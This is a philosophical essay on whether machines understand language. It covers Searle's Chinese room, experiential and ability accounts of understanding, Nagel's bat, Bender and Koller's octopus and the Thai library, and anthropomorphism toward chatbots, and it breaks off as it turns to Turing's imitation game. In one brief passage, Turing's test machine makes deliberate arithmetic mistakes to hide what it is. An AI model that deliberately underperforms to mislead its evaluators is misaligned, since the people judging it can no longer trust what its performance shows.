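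Searle is right that these are two questions, just as what measles is and how to recognise it are two questions. But he bases his claim that computation can occur without understanding on the Chinese room itself, so his answer gives no new reason to anyone who doubts that argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics also point out that the things we take for granted are sometimes false. If we had the same evidence that a robot understands as we have for people, our habit of presupposing minds in our own species wouldn't justify treating the robot differently. Larry Hauser argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* that whether computers think is itself a question about other minds, so a reply about other minds is hardly irrelevant.

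Searle did treat behaviour as evidence, though as evidence that other facts can outweigh. He wrote that if a robot behaved like a person across a wide range of situations, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would change our minds if we learned that a formal program accounted for what it did. How easily other facts can outweigh behaviour depends on what understanding is. If it is a private experience, behaviour is at best an indirect sign of it, whereas if it is an ability to do certain things, doing them is about as direct as evidence gets.

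### Understanding as an experience

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson described Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. Both men hear the same sounds, but Strawson held that their experiences differ, because there is an experience of understanding what one hears. Anyone who has learned a foreign language will probably recognise this. Speech that used to be a blur comes to sound like words and statements, and it becomes hard to hear it as a blur again.

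Terry Horgan relied more heavily on experience in defending Searle. In a 2013 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said the real moral of the Chinese room is that genuine intentionality requires "internal states with intrinsic phenomenal character that is inherently intentional". The phenomenal character of a state is what it is like to be in it. Horgan is therefore claiming that certain experiences are by nature about things, and that a system without them has no thoughts of its own about anything. If he is right, a computer that has no experiences cannot understand anything, however well it converses.

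In Strawson's broadcast example, Jacques has an experience that Jack lacks, which suggests only that understanding speech normally has an experiential side. It doesn't follow that Jacques understands *because* he has the experience. Suppose a drug gave Jack the same sense of following the news, but he still couldn't say whether the story was about an election or a flood. Most people would say that he only felt as if he understood. Jacques also still understands French during dreamless sleep, when he experiences nothing.

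The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you ask a man for the sum of 5 and 7 and he answers 12. As he heard the question, he had the conscious experience of understanding "what is the sum of 10 and 14", although everything else in him was in the right state for adding 5 and 7. If the experience determines what he understood, he misunderstood a question that he answered correctly, and he might go on misunderstanding such questions all his life without anyone noticing. It seems more natural to say that he understood the question and had an odd experience.

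Searle's own position is unclear. In 1982, he denied that understanding "is the name of a feeling or experience", but ten years later he said that the mind consists of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, "right down to the ground". Hauser (1997), who quotes both statements in *Searle's Chinese Box*, doubts that Searle can hold both views.

The two remarks may be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Searle the view that genuine intentional states must be at least *potentially* conscious. Jacques would then understand French in his sleep because he could have the right conscious states if someone woke him and spoke to him. This explains how he can understand while asleep, but it also makes understanding depend partly on what he is able to do or undergo.

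### Understanding as an ability

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a case of sudden understanding in his *Philosophical Investigations*. One person writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another tries to work out the rule. Then the second person says, "Now I can go on." He might have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he might only have felt that the series was easy, and written down 41.

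Wittgenstein argued that none of these events is the understanding itself. Someone could think of the formula without knowing how to use it, or feel at ease and then get stuck. We decide whether the man was right to say he could go on by looking at the circumstances, such as whether he has learned algebra, and at whether he does go on.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein's considerations, including the point that people learn words in public, imply that a speaker's subjective state is irrelevant if they use language appropriately. The point about learning supports this less than it might seem to, because children also learn the word "headache" from adults who can observe only their behaviour, and few people would conclude that the pain is irrelevant to what the word means.

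A single good performance isn't enough to show an ability. Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that understanding is part of knowing how to do things, imagined a drunkard at a chessboard who makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute it to luck if most of his other moves break the rules or have nothing to do with the position. They would also want to know whether he would repeat the move in a similar game, appreciate it if somebody else made it, and be able to explain the threat it answered. So Ryle's account doesn't imply that every correct answer shows understanding, but it leaves open how wide the range of related performances has to be. Searle's room can answer written questions about hamburgers but can't pick one out from a tray, and people who agree that understanding is an ability may disagree about whether that matters.

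Daniel Dennett proposed a way of deciding when to attribute beliefs and understanding. To adopt what he called the *intentional stance* towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. If a neighbour has read that the water will be shut off at noon, and she likes tea in the afternoon, we can predict, without knowing anything about her brain, that she will fill a kettle in the morning.

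Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set. The intentional stance is worth adopting when it predicts behaviour that the other two would miss or could predict only with enormous effort. Saying that a thermostat *believes* the room is cold and *wants* it warmer lets us predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from knowing what thermostats are for.

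Searle had already attacked John McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. He objected that a science of mind has to say what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and that the distinction can't depend on the observer. Otherwise anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. The worry about observers has a good answer, because whether a strategy predicts well is not up to the person who uses it, and attributing desires to a hurricane doesn't help forecast its path. But Searle also wanted to know what a belief *is*, and a rule for when to attribute beliefs may not settle that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett held that such attributions are instruments for predicting behaviour and don't describe intrinsic properties, even when we make them about ourselves. That is a strong claim to accept only because the attributions predict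 well.

The intentional stance does cast doubt on Searle's treatment of the robot, though. He thought we would stop attributing mental states to it once we could explain its behaviour by its program. A complete account of the neighbour's neurons might also explain, without mentioning beliefs, what made her hand turn the tap, but we wouldn't conclude that she had no idea the water was going off. An explanation at one level doesn't usually rule out an explanation at another, so Searle needs some further reason why a program is different. Dennett suspected that the reason had to do with consciousness. He thought Searle had confused the claim that syntax can't give a system meaning with the claim that it can't give a system *consciousness* of meaning.

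### How well the feeling tracks the ability

The experience of understanding and the ability do not always go together, so a judge cannot always infer one from the other. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied one way in which the two differ. Participants first learned to rate their understanding of a device on a seven-point scale, with examples of slight, moderate and thorough knowledge of a crossbow. They rated themselves on a long list of devices. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of them work, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a helicopter, and rated again how well they had understood each one at the start. After that they answered a harder question about each, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating.

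People's ratings consistently fell after they tried to explain, by roughly a point on average. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It appeared for both machines and natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge themselves much more accurately on facts, procedures and narratives. A person who believes she knows the capital of Peru, how to bake a cake or what happened in a film usually won't have to revise that belief much when asked to show it, so the illusion is not simply general overconfidence.

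Explaining how something works seems to expose the illusion better than thinking about it. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a summary by Philip Fernbach and three colleagues of their experiments on political policies. People asked to explain in detail how a policy would work came to think they understood it less well, but asking for reasons to support the policy did not have this effect. Fernbach's group also found that explaining made people's views more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated some of these experiments in 2021, with several hundred people in each. They did not find that explaining moderated people's views, but people again reported understanding the policies less after trying to explain them.

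Rozenblit and Keil's results don't establish that people mean an ability by "understanding", because the rating scale described understanding as knowing how the parts of a device work together. By that standard, a participant who couldn't explain a zip had to lower her rating. Someone who has repaired zips for years might also explain them poorly in writing. Still, participants who struggled to explain a device generally became less confident that they had understood it, and didn't protest that they were just bad at explaining it.

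Scientific training may not stop people from overestimating how much they understand. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, writes that most people's explanations of how the world works are coarse and full of gaps, and that on some recent views scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that understanding and the sense of understanding are often disconnected, and that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists overestimate their understanding too.

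These findings weaken Searle's argument less than one might expect. They concern people who feel that they understand and then can't explain, whereas the man in the room gives good answers and feels that he understands nothing. The fact that people often overestimate their understanding doesn't show that they ever underestimate it. Moreover, the man doesn't know what Chinese words mean. Knowing a word's meaning is more like knowing a country's capital than knowing how a helicopter works, and people seem fairly good at judging whether they know facts of that kind. However, Rozenblit and Keil's participants were judging what they themselves knew at that moment. In self-projection, a judge reports on a situation he has only imagined, and no harder follow-up question could show him he was wrong.

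### Seeming to understand nothing

Even so, Hauser's suggestion that the man might understand Chinese without knowing it is worth considering. Hauser points out that when an ordinary English speaker doesn't understand Chinese, both she and anyone who talks to her in Chinese can tell. Searle designed his room so that these two kinds of evidence conflict, because the man thinks he doesn't understand Chinese but his answers suggest that he does.

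Hauser argues that the man's report settles the question only if we have already assumed that thought is a kind of private experience, about which the person who has it is the authority. Behaviourists don't give the first-person view that authority, and neither do functionalists, who hold that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. An experiment meant to decide between their theories and Searle's can't start by assuming that his is right. Hauser also doubts that anyone could carry out such a program by hand, and suspects that a person with a good enough memory to do it might learn what the symbols mean along the way.

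Searle replied to the general complaint that he relies on intuition in a 1988 passage that Hauser quotes. He insisted that the story is meant to remind us that manipulating symbols is different from understanding them, and that his point isn't that he is "inclined to say" he doesn't understand Chinese when perhaps he does. But this reply just falls back on the claim that syntax isn't enough for meaning. Hauser accepts that claim for formal systems in general but, like several of Searle's other critics, denies that it settles anything about a *running* program.

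Searle's original paper contained a better reply. He explained the difference between the English and Chinese cases by saying that he knows what the English sentences mean but doesn't have "the faintest idea" what the Chinese ones mean. Not knowing what they mean is more than lacking a feeling, and it is why he couldn't use a Chinese menu to order a hamburger.

A woman might swear that she has forgotten all her school French, yet find herself walking to the station after a stranger in Lyon tells her, in French, that it is the second street on the left. She understood him, even though she didn't think she could. We would expect unconscious understanding to look like this. The man in the Chinese room doesn't respond this way. If someone slipped him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would look up the symbols and send out an alarmed reply, but he wouldn't try to leave.

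This seems to me a decisive answer on behalf of the man, but it raises a problem for anyone who thinks that understanding is an experience. It relies on what he can't do, as Ryle would have advised, rather than on how things seem to him. Once abilities count, the fluent answers count too, since something in the room can respond sensibly in Chinese to a question about hamburgers. Searle would say that even a Chinese subsystem in the man's head would know only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". That is certainly all the English speaker knows about the symbols, but he can't find out by introspection whether anything else in his head knows more.

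### Whether evolution could have selected a feeling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents another argument against Searle, which does not depend on what the man can introspect. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. According to Searle, a system could behave in every circumstance like one that understands, and yet understand nothing.
2. Natural selection favours some creatures over others only because of differences in what they do.
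3. So natural selection could not have favoured creatures that understand over creatures that merely process information and behave the same way.
4. So genuine understanding gives no advantage, and it is a mystery why it evolved.

Predators and mates would respond the same way to both kinds of creature. On this view, understanding is *epiphenomenal*, meaning it occurs but has no effects.

The step from 3 to 4 is weak, because a thing can have an effect even if something else could have done the same job. Our blood carries oxygen with haemoglobin, which contains iron, while octopus blood uses a copper-based protein. Haemoglobin is no less useful to us because another molecule could have done its work. Natural selection can act only on the variations that actually arise. If our ancestors happened to get their flexible behaviour from brains that produced real understanding, selection would have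 favoured those brains over duller ones, even if a system of water pipes could have behaved just as well. Searle can say this consistently, because he holds that mental states cause behaviour.

A trait can evolve without being useful. The heart's thumping sound evolved along with its pumping, but the sound didn't help anyone survive. The experience of understanding might have evolved along with the ability in the same way. The argument from evolution therefore doesn't refute the experiential account, even the version in which the experience does nothing.

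That version has a different problem. If the experience of understanding has no effect on behaviour, it has no effect on what people *say* about it. Jacques would report that he follows the news, and Jack that he doesn't, whether or not either of them had any experiences. Likewise, when a philosopher imagines himself in a locked room and announces that he would understand nothing, his announcement is behaviour, and an experience that never affects behaviour can't be part of the reason he makes it. Anyone who uses introspection as evidence of understanding should therefore hold that the experience has some effect on what people do.

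## The charge that judging by one's own case is anthropocentric

A judge who introspects reliably about herself may still learn nothing about a bat or a computer by imagining herself in its place. Critics of self-projection often express this worry by calling the method anthropocentric, but they can mean different things by that. Some mean that humans can't imagine minds so different from their own. Others mean that a judge with a different kind of mind would reach a different verdict by the same method. The most serious charge is that the method changes the meaning of "understands" to "does what I do when I understand".

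### How far imagination reaches

The best-known argument about the limits of imagination is in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Nagel chose bats because hardly anyone doubts that mammals have experiences, yet bats perceive the world in a way that we don't. Most bats emit rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to tell an object's distance, size, shape, movement and texture about as well as we can by sight. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in his mouth at dusk, and hanging upside down in an attic all day. At best, this tells him what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought he couldn't find out by adding to or subtracting from his own experience.

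Nagel asked his readers to consider intelligent bats or Martians who try to conceive of human experience and fail. If they decided that there was nothing precise it is like to be human, they would be wrong, and we know this because we know what it is like. Nagel likewise did not conclude that there is nothing it is like to be a bat. So a judge who tries and fails to imagine being a language model has learned something about his imagination but very little about the model.

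We can often take up another person's point of view, but Nagel expected less success the more the other differs from us. He thought that even the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth was inaccessible to him. He also thought that we could ascribe general types of experience to an animal from its structure and behaviour, though we couldn't know their specific character. For example, we can say that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, and that their sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception.

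A judge of understanding may not need to know the specific character of a creature's experience. If a bat swerves around a wire and catches a moth, it seems to know where both are, and a researcher can investigate this without knowing how echolocation feels to the bat. The limit Nagel described is therefore a serious problem mainly for people who think understanding consists partly in having certain experiences. Nagel does not support testing for *experience* by behaviour either, since he thought robots could behave like people and experience nothing.

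The report from the Chinese room has the same defect as the report from the attic, as Haugeland's objection showed. The defect is harder to notice in the Chinese room because a man with a rulebook is easy to imagine.

### Judges made of something else

In Terry Bisson's very short science-fiction story "They're Made Out of Meat" (Bisson, 1991), published in *OMNI*, the judges are two aliens discussing the inhabitants of Earth. One reports that humans are meat all the way through. The other finds this ridiculous. Machines sent the radio signals from Earth, so he wants to meet whoever made the machines. He suggests that humans might only pass through a meat stage, or might have a plasma brain inside a meat head. When he hears that the brain is meat too, he asks what does the thinking.

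In Bisson's story, the alien who doubts that meat can think eventually accepts that it does, after learning that his colleague's team has probed several humans and studied the species for several human lifetimes. The two then agree to erase the records and mark the sector unoccupied, because they don't want to talk to meat. The aliens behave badly, but they get the facts right without imagining what it would be like to be made of meat. Their case is a reminder that a strong feeling that some material couldn't think may be wrong, and that evidence can overcome it.

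A closer parallel to Searle's method would involve a different alien, a philosopher with a plasma brain who knows no English. Given a complete description of an English speaker's neurons, she works through their firings by hand, much as Searle's man operates the water pipes. She notices that she understands no English and concludes that the English speaker's brain doesn't either. She is wrong, even though, like Searle, she introspected while running the process and applied what she found to something else that runs it.

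Searle's answer is that simulating the pattern of neuron firings leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states. On his view, the alien's introspection is correct, and her mistake is to assume that the brain has nothing she lacks. But a defender of computers can likewise say that the man with the rulebook lacks something a computer has, as Fodor did when he objected to having a person come between one symbol and the next. We can't settle which of these differences matters without knowing which causal powers produce understanding, and neither philosopher can discover that by introspecting.

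The choice of judge matters even among humans. In a footnote, van Duijn and colleagues call the Chinese room tendentious because it treats a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible. A native speaker in Searle's place would follow the same rules and understand every story. Searle could fairly reply that the speaker understands because she already knew Chinese, and that his argument needs only a language the operator can't read, such as an invented one.

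Still, nobody would infer from *her* understanding that the computer understands. Her introspective report depends on what she knew before she went in, and so does Searle's report that he doesn't understand. His report is therefore no better evidence about the machine than hers.

Psychologists have also found that judgements about machines vary with the judge's background. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a study by Spatola and colleagues, who showed people examples of humans interacting with robots. Some participants held animistic beliefs, which attribute life or spirit to objects and places. Among East Asian participants, such beliefs made them readier to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants it was the other way round. This doesn't show that no verdict about a robot is correct.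 It does suggest that a judge's impression needs checking against something that doesn't vary with the judge. (A test can fail to provide this if its designers built it around human habits.)

### Searle's Martians and dogs

Some of Searle's phrasing can be read as defining understanding as whatever goes on in him when he reads English, which invites the charge that he made understanding human by definition. He repeatedly compares the room with "the sense in which I understand stories in English". He also says that a Chinese subsystem in his head would have nothing "even remotely like" what the English speaker has.

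That reading is unfair to Searle. He made the comparison to test Newell and Simon's claim, which was about understanding in the human sense. He also denied that understanding requires a human brain. He wrote that Martians might have intentionality though their brains were made of different stuff. He called this an empirical question, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He allowed that an artificial nervous system might think, possibly one using different chemical principles from ours.

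The comparison with photosynthesis makes this defence look stronger than it is. A biologist could test a Martian plant for photosynthesis by checking whether it used light to build sugars, whatever pigment it contained. It is much less clear what she should measure to find out whether a Martian has intentionality.

Searle comes closest to answering this charge when he discusses animals. He thought we find it natural to attribute intentionality to apes, monkeys and dogs roughly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because we can see that they are made of "stuff similar to our own", such as an eye, a nose and skin. The Martians' brains are, by hypothesis, not made of similar stuff, so the case for attributing intentionality to them has to rest on their behaviour.

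But, as with the robot, Searle would withdraw the attribution if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour and that the physical substance was irrelevant. A program that reproduced everything a Martian's brain does wouldn't by itself count against the Martian, because Searle accepted that human brains can also be described as running programs. He would want to know whether the Martian's brain contributes something that the program leaves out. If a computer running the program behaves exactly as the Martian does, no behavioural experiment can answer this, including asking the Martian, because the computer will give the same reply.

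Searle also says that only something with the same causal powers as brains can have intentionality. If this means *all* the causal powers of brains, it excludes the Martians. If it means only the powers that produce intentionality, it is true but doesn't help anyone recognise those powers. So he leaves open whether Martians understand, without explaining how anyone could find out.

It doesn't follow that Searle was wrong about dogs, or anthropocentric. Hyslop's principle that like causes have like effects justifies the comparison with humans. A dog's brain has neurons and synapses that work much as ours do, which is a good reason to expect some of the same results. Searle's examples are odd, since noses and skin don't think and a robot could have both. Still, physical similarity can be good evidence without being a requirement. Psychologists who argue from humans to other animals rely on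 it too. When it is missing, as with the Martians, we lose one reason to believe that they understand and have to look for others.

### An octopus on the cable

In recent arguments about language models, people who judge by their own case now imagine themselves learning a language rather than running a program. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) is the most influential example. In it, Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning.

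They defined *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a text file, and *meaning* as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers use them to convey. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. To understand an expression *e* is to work out the intent *i* behind it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is not part of the language.

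In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps into the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and he learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

O does well at first, because the islanders mostly exchange pleasantries. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but he has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller think he would give himself away here, although in their story the bear eats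 A before that can happen.

This is a bolder claim than Searle's. Searle allowed that the room's answers might be perfect, whereas Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar question about a bear, the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots answer such questions with sensible advice, so the bear no longer illustrates the argument well, but people still apply the argument to newer systems. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, which discusses how to teach the paper, Guerzhoy (2024) takes the octopus to stand for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 as well as GPT-2.

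A chatbot's good answer about bears doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the chatbot may have read a great deal about bears, while their octopus had only the islanders' conversation. Many chatbots also learn from more than text. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument makes no strong prediction about models that also learn from images or are further trained to produce something other than text. One emergency is also a poor test. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that the octopus test has severe drawbacks similar to those of Turing's original test.

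The octopus argument is appealing partly because readers put themselves in the octopus's place. They imagine listening to the cable without ever having seen a coconut, and it seems obvious that they would never find out what one was. But Bender and Koller also give an example that doesn't require this. Suppose a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program running or any sample inputs and outputs. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. The question is whether the model could learn that function from the code alone.

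The argument against learning meaning from form is about how much information the training data contain. Real Java code often includes tests that state the correct output for a particular input, and a model might learn something from those. This would be consistent with the argument, because the tests supply some of the input-output pairs that the model was supposed to lack. Since the argument doesn't depend on how things seem to an imaginary octopus, showing that we are bad at imagining octopuses wouldn't refute it.

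The definition of meaning matters more. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* calls the proof straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. If meaning relates language to something outside it, a system whose only contact with the world is through language can't learn meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) makes a similar point about "understanding". Text is enough to learn from if understanding means structural knowledge, but if it means being able to act in the world, a learner also needs motor skills and has to connect them with words. O might have a good deal of structural knowledge about the role of coconuts in the islanders' plans without being able to fetch one.

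A more ambitious reply is that the structure of text matches the structure of the world closely enough to give words their meanings. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus story is most forceful if representations can be about the world only through causal or informational contact with it. Some philosophers think a system's representations could also be about things because the relations among the representations match the relations among the things.

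Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey evidence that such matches exist in *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words, pictures or sounds. In a good embedding, "cat" gets numbers close to those for "kitten" and far from those for "truck". If a separate embedding of images places cats, kittens and trucks at similar relative distances, one could try to match words to pictures from the distances alone. In one of the surveyed studies, Schnaus and colleagues did this without any paired examples. They matched up to 100% of the items correctly in a small trial with ten categories. With a method that can handle larger problems, they correctly classified 51.1% of the images in a standard collection, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

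Aho and colleagues gave their simulated learner the correct word-image pairs for about 21 concepts. It could then match two new words to two new images correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was given the pairs for 83 concepts, its accuracy rose to about 90%.

These results count against Bender and Koller's claim that O, the octopus, couldn't pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical objects. If O had also seen a good deal of island life, without hearing anyone name anything, the patterns he had learned from the cable might let him do better than chance. So text does seem to carry some information about which things its words stand for. But the researchers needed images as well as text, and O has only the messages, so the results don't show that a text-only model can connect words to things by itself. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the common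 structure might come from the methods used to make embeddings, or from the human conditions under which all the data arose.

### Learning Thai from Thai books

Bender returned to the subject in 2023 with *Thought Experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, this time asking her readers to imagine themselves as the learner. You are in the library and don't know Thai. You have unlimited time and good Thai food, but nobody to talk to. You have access to every book except those with pictures or non-Thai writing. Could you learn to understand written Thai?

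People have suggested various strategies to Bender. You might look for an illustrated encyclopedia, or for English terms in scientific articles, but she has removed both. You might find the most common strings of letters and guess that they are grammatical words like "and" or "to". Bender replies that this would be hard because Thai doesn't put spaces between words, that it relies on what you already know about languages, and that you would learn little about what the books say from grammatical words. You might recognise a translation of a book you know well from its layout, but that also relies on outside knowledge. Or you might compare the vocabulary in different parts of the library. She says this could sort words by topic, but you still wouldn't know what any of them mean. She allows that you could become very good at telling what Thai text looks like, and might even write some that a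 Thai speaker could make sense of, but she denies that you would then know Thai.

The history of decipherment supports Bender's view of human readers. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, in 1952 without a bilingual text. But he guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns, and the language turned out to be an early form of Greek, which scholars could already read. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, an older Cretan script whose language seems unrelated to any known language. Scholars have only a small amount of text in Linear A, though, while Bender's reader has a whole library.

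The reader in the library has much that a model trained only on Thai text lacks. She speaks another language, so she already has concepts she could attach Thai words to. She has eaten, been ill and lost things. She knows what libraries, recipes and novels are, and can guess what people are likely to write about. She also wants to find out what the books mean, and can form a hypothesis and look for a page that would refute it.

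The model has some advantages over her. It can learn from far more text than she could read in a lifetime. Training changes its internal connections after each batch of text, so it can pick up a pattern without consciously noticing it or writing it down. It can keep track of how millions of expressions occur together, while she would struggle with a few hundred. Commercial models usually also learn from material that Bender removed from the library, including other languages, translations and, in many cases, pictures.

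The reader lacks some of the model's advantages. If she had all of them and more, her failure would be a good reason to expect the model to fail. Bender's replies suggest this reasoning, since she keeps pointing out that the successful strategies use knowledge a model doesn't have. But the reader could probably never write a good Thai essay about irrigation, however long she stayed, and language models can. So imagining ourselves in the library would have misled us about how well a machine can learn to *write* from text, and it is hard to see why it should be a better guide to whether a machine can learn to understand.

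Bender would reply that writing well is a matter of form, and that she never denied a model could learn form. That is true, but the distinction between form and meaning comes from her theory of meaning. Readers don't discover it by imagining themselves in the library, and those who accept the theory hardly need the thought experiment.

Another strategy is to align the embeddings of two languages. Ramidi and Scharp mention methods that do this with a small dictionary and others that need no labelled pairs. A reader with a computer and a large collection of English text might therefore find English equivalents for many Thai words, but this would help her only because she already understands English. A model that had learned both languages from text alone could translate between them, and Bender could still ask what connects either language to the world.

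### Reading oneself into a chatbot

Self-projection can also lead people to attribute understanding too readily. In the octopus story, for example, Bender and Koller explain that O fools A only because she assumes his messages come from someone with intentions and works out what such a person would mean. They add that people became attached to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, even though they knew it was artificial.

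In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) proposes an explanation he calls "human projective introspection". Suppose a chatbot writes that it feels a diffuse unease at the thought of being erased. Readers make sense of the sentence using what they know of unease, loss and the fear of death from their own lives, so it seems to express a feeling that the chatbot has. But the model learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had such feelings, and it could have picked up the words without the feelings.

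Freire and colleagues compare the effect to seeing a face in the clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They suggest that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. The effect can also occur without words. In a 1944 experiment that they cite, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of triangles and a circle moving. In the first group, all but one of the 34 viewers described the shapes as living things, usually people, and many told a story of pursuit and escape.

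In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that about two-thirds of the 300 American adults they surveyed gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences. Khadangi notes that people who used it more often gave it a higher chance.

These figures don't show that two-thirds of people are mistaken. Giving ChatGPT a small chance of having experiences is different from believing that it has them, and some philosophers would think a small chance reasonable. The participants were also judging experience, which may not be necessary for understanding. And the survey doesn't show how people reached their answers. Frequent users may project more because they have had more conversations, but people who are inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may also enjoy using it more. The triangles are better evidence of error, because nobody thinks a drawn triangle can be frightened.

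The chatbot user and Searle both judge by their own case, yet they tend to reach opposite verdicts. The user imagines writing the chatbot's sentences, and anyone who wrote such sentences would understand them. Searle imagines doing by hand the work of the mechanism that produces them, which a person might do without understanding anything. Someone could imagine both for the same chatbot. The method gives no basis for choosing between them, so she would need some other reason to prefer one verdict.

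### What remains of the charge

The complaint about imagination is sound when a judge treats a failure to imagine something as evidence that it isn't there. It is weaker if understanding is an ability, because we can often find out what a bat can do without knowing how it feels to be one. The complaint about the judge is stronger because it applies on either view of understanding. The alien philosopher and the Chinese reader both report accurately on themselves, but we can't learn from either report whether the thing they are imitating understands.

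The charge that judging by one's own case makes understanding human by definition fails against Searle, who allowed that Martians could understand. It also fails against Bender and Koller. They said explicitly that they meant "human-analogous" understanding, and their definition requires a grasp of communicative intents, which an alien or a robot might have. Searle is more open to the complaint that he never says what evidence could show that an unfamiliar mind understands. Someone who judges by his own case might reply that by "understanding" he simply means what he does when he reads English. He is free to use the word that way, but then his claim that machines don't understand means only that they don't do what he does.

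Critics of self-projection can't entirely avoid the human case either. If Wittgenstein was right about how people learn mental words, we have to begin with human examples when we ask whether a machine or a Martian understands. That need not be anthropocentric, as long as later evidence can show that some feature of those examples, such as having neurons or having once seen a coconut, isn't essential to understanding.

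## Testing by conversation: Turing's imitation game

Turing's imitation game also takes a human being as its example of a thinker, but the interrogator only has to question the machine, not imagine being it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) used this game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He didn't want to answer that question by studying how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", because the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll.

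### The players and the typed channel

Turing began with a version without a computer. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about his hair, he might claim that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and probably does best by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

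Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. He left it unclear whether the machine should still pretend to be a woman, but later in the paper a man plays the part of B. In the version most people now regard as standard, the machine pretends to be human.

The interrogator can't see, hear or touch the witnesses, and communicates with them by teleprinter, a device for sending typed messages. Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, and saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He thought penalising a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions" would be as unfair as penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The witnesses can boast about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration.

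Mill believed that other people had minds because their bodies and behaviour resembled his own. The typed channel hides the body and any behaviour that can't be put into text. Turing thought these shouldn't influence the judge, but someone who thinks that having a brain matters will say that the channel hides relevant evidence. The channel also hides how each witness arrives at its answers, which mattered a great deal to Searle.

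Written questions can still test a wide range of abilities. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, finds a checkmate, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. Its answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

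*Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a test of systems that converse in speech rather than typing, in which human judges were right about 73% of the time. These were different systems from the ones in the typed tests, so we can't tell from this result how much hearing a voice helps.

### The five-minute forecast

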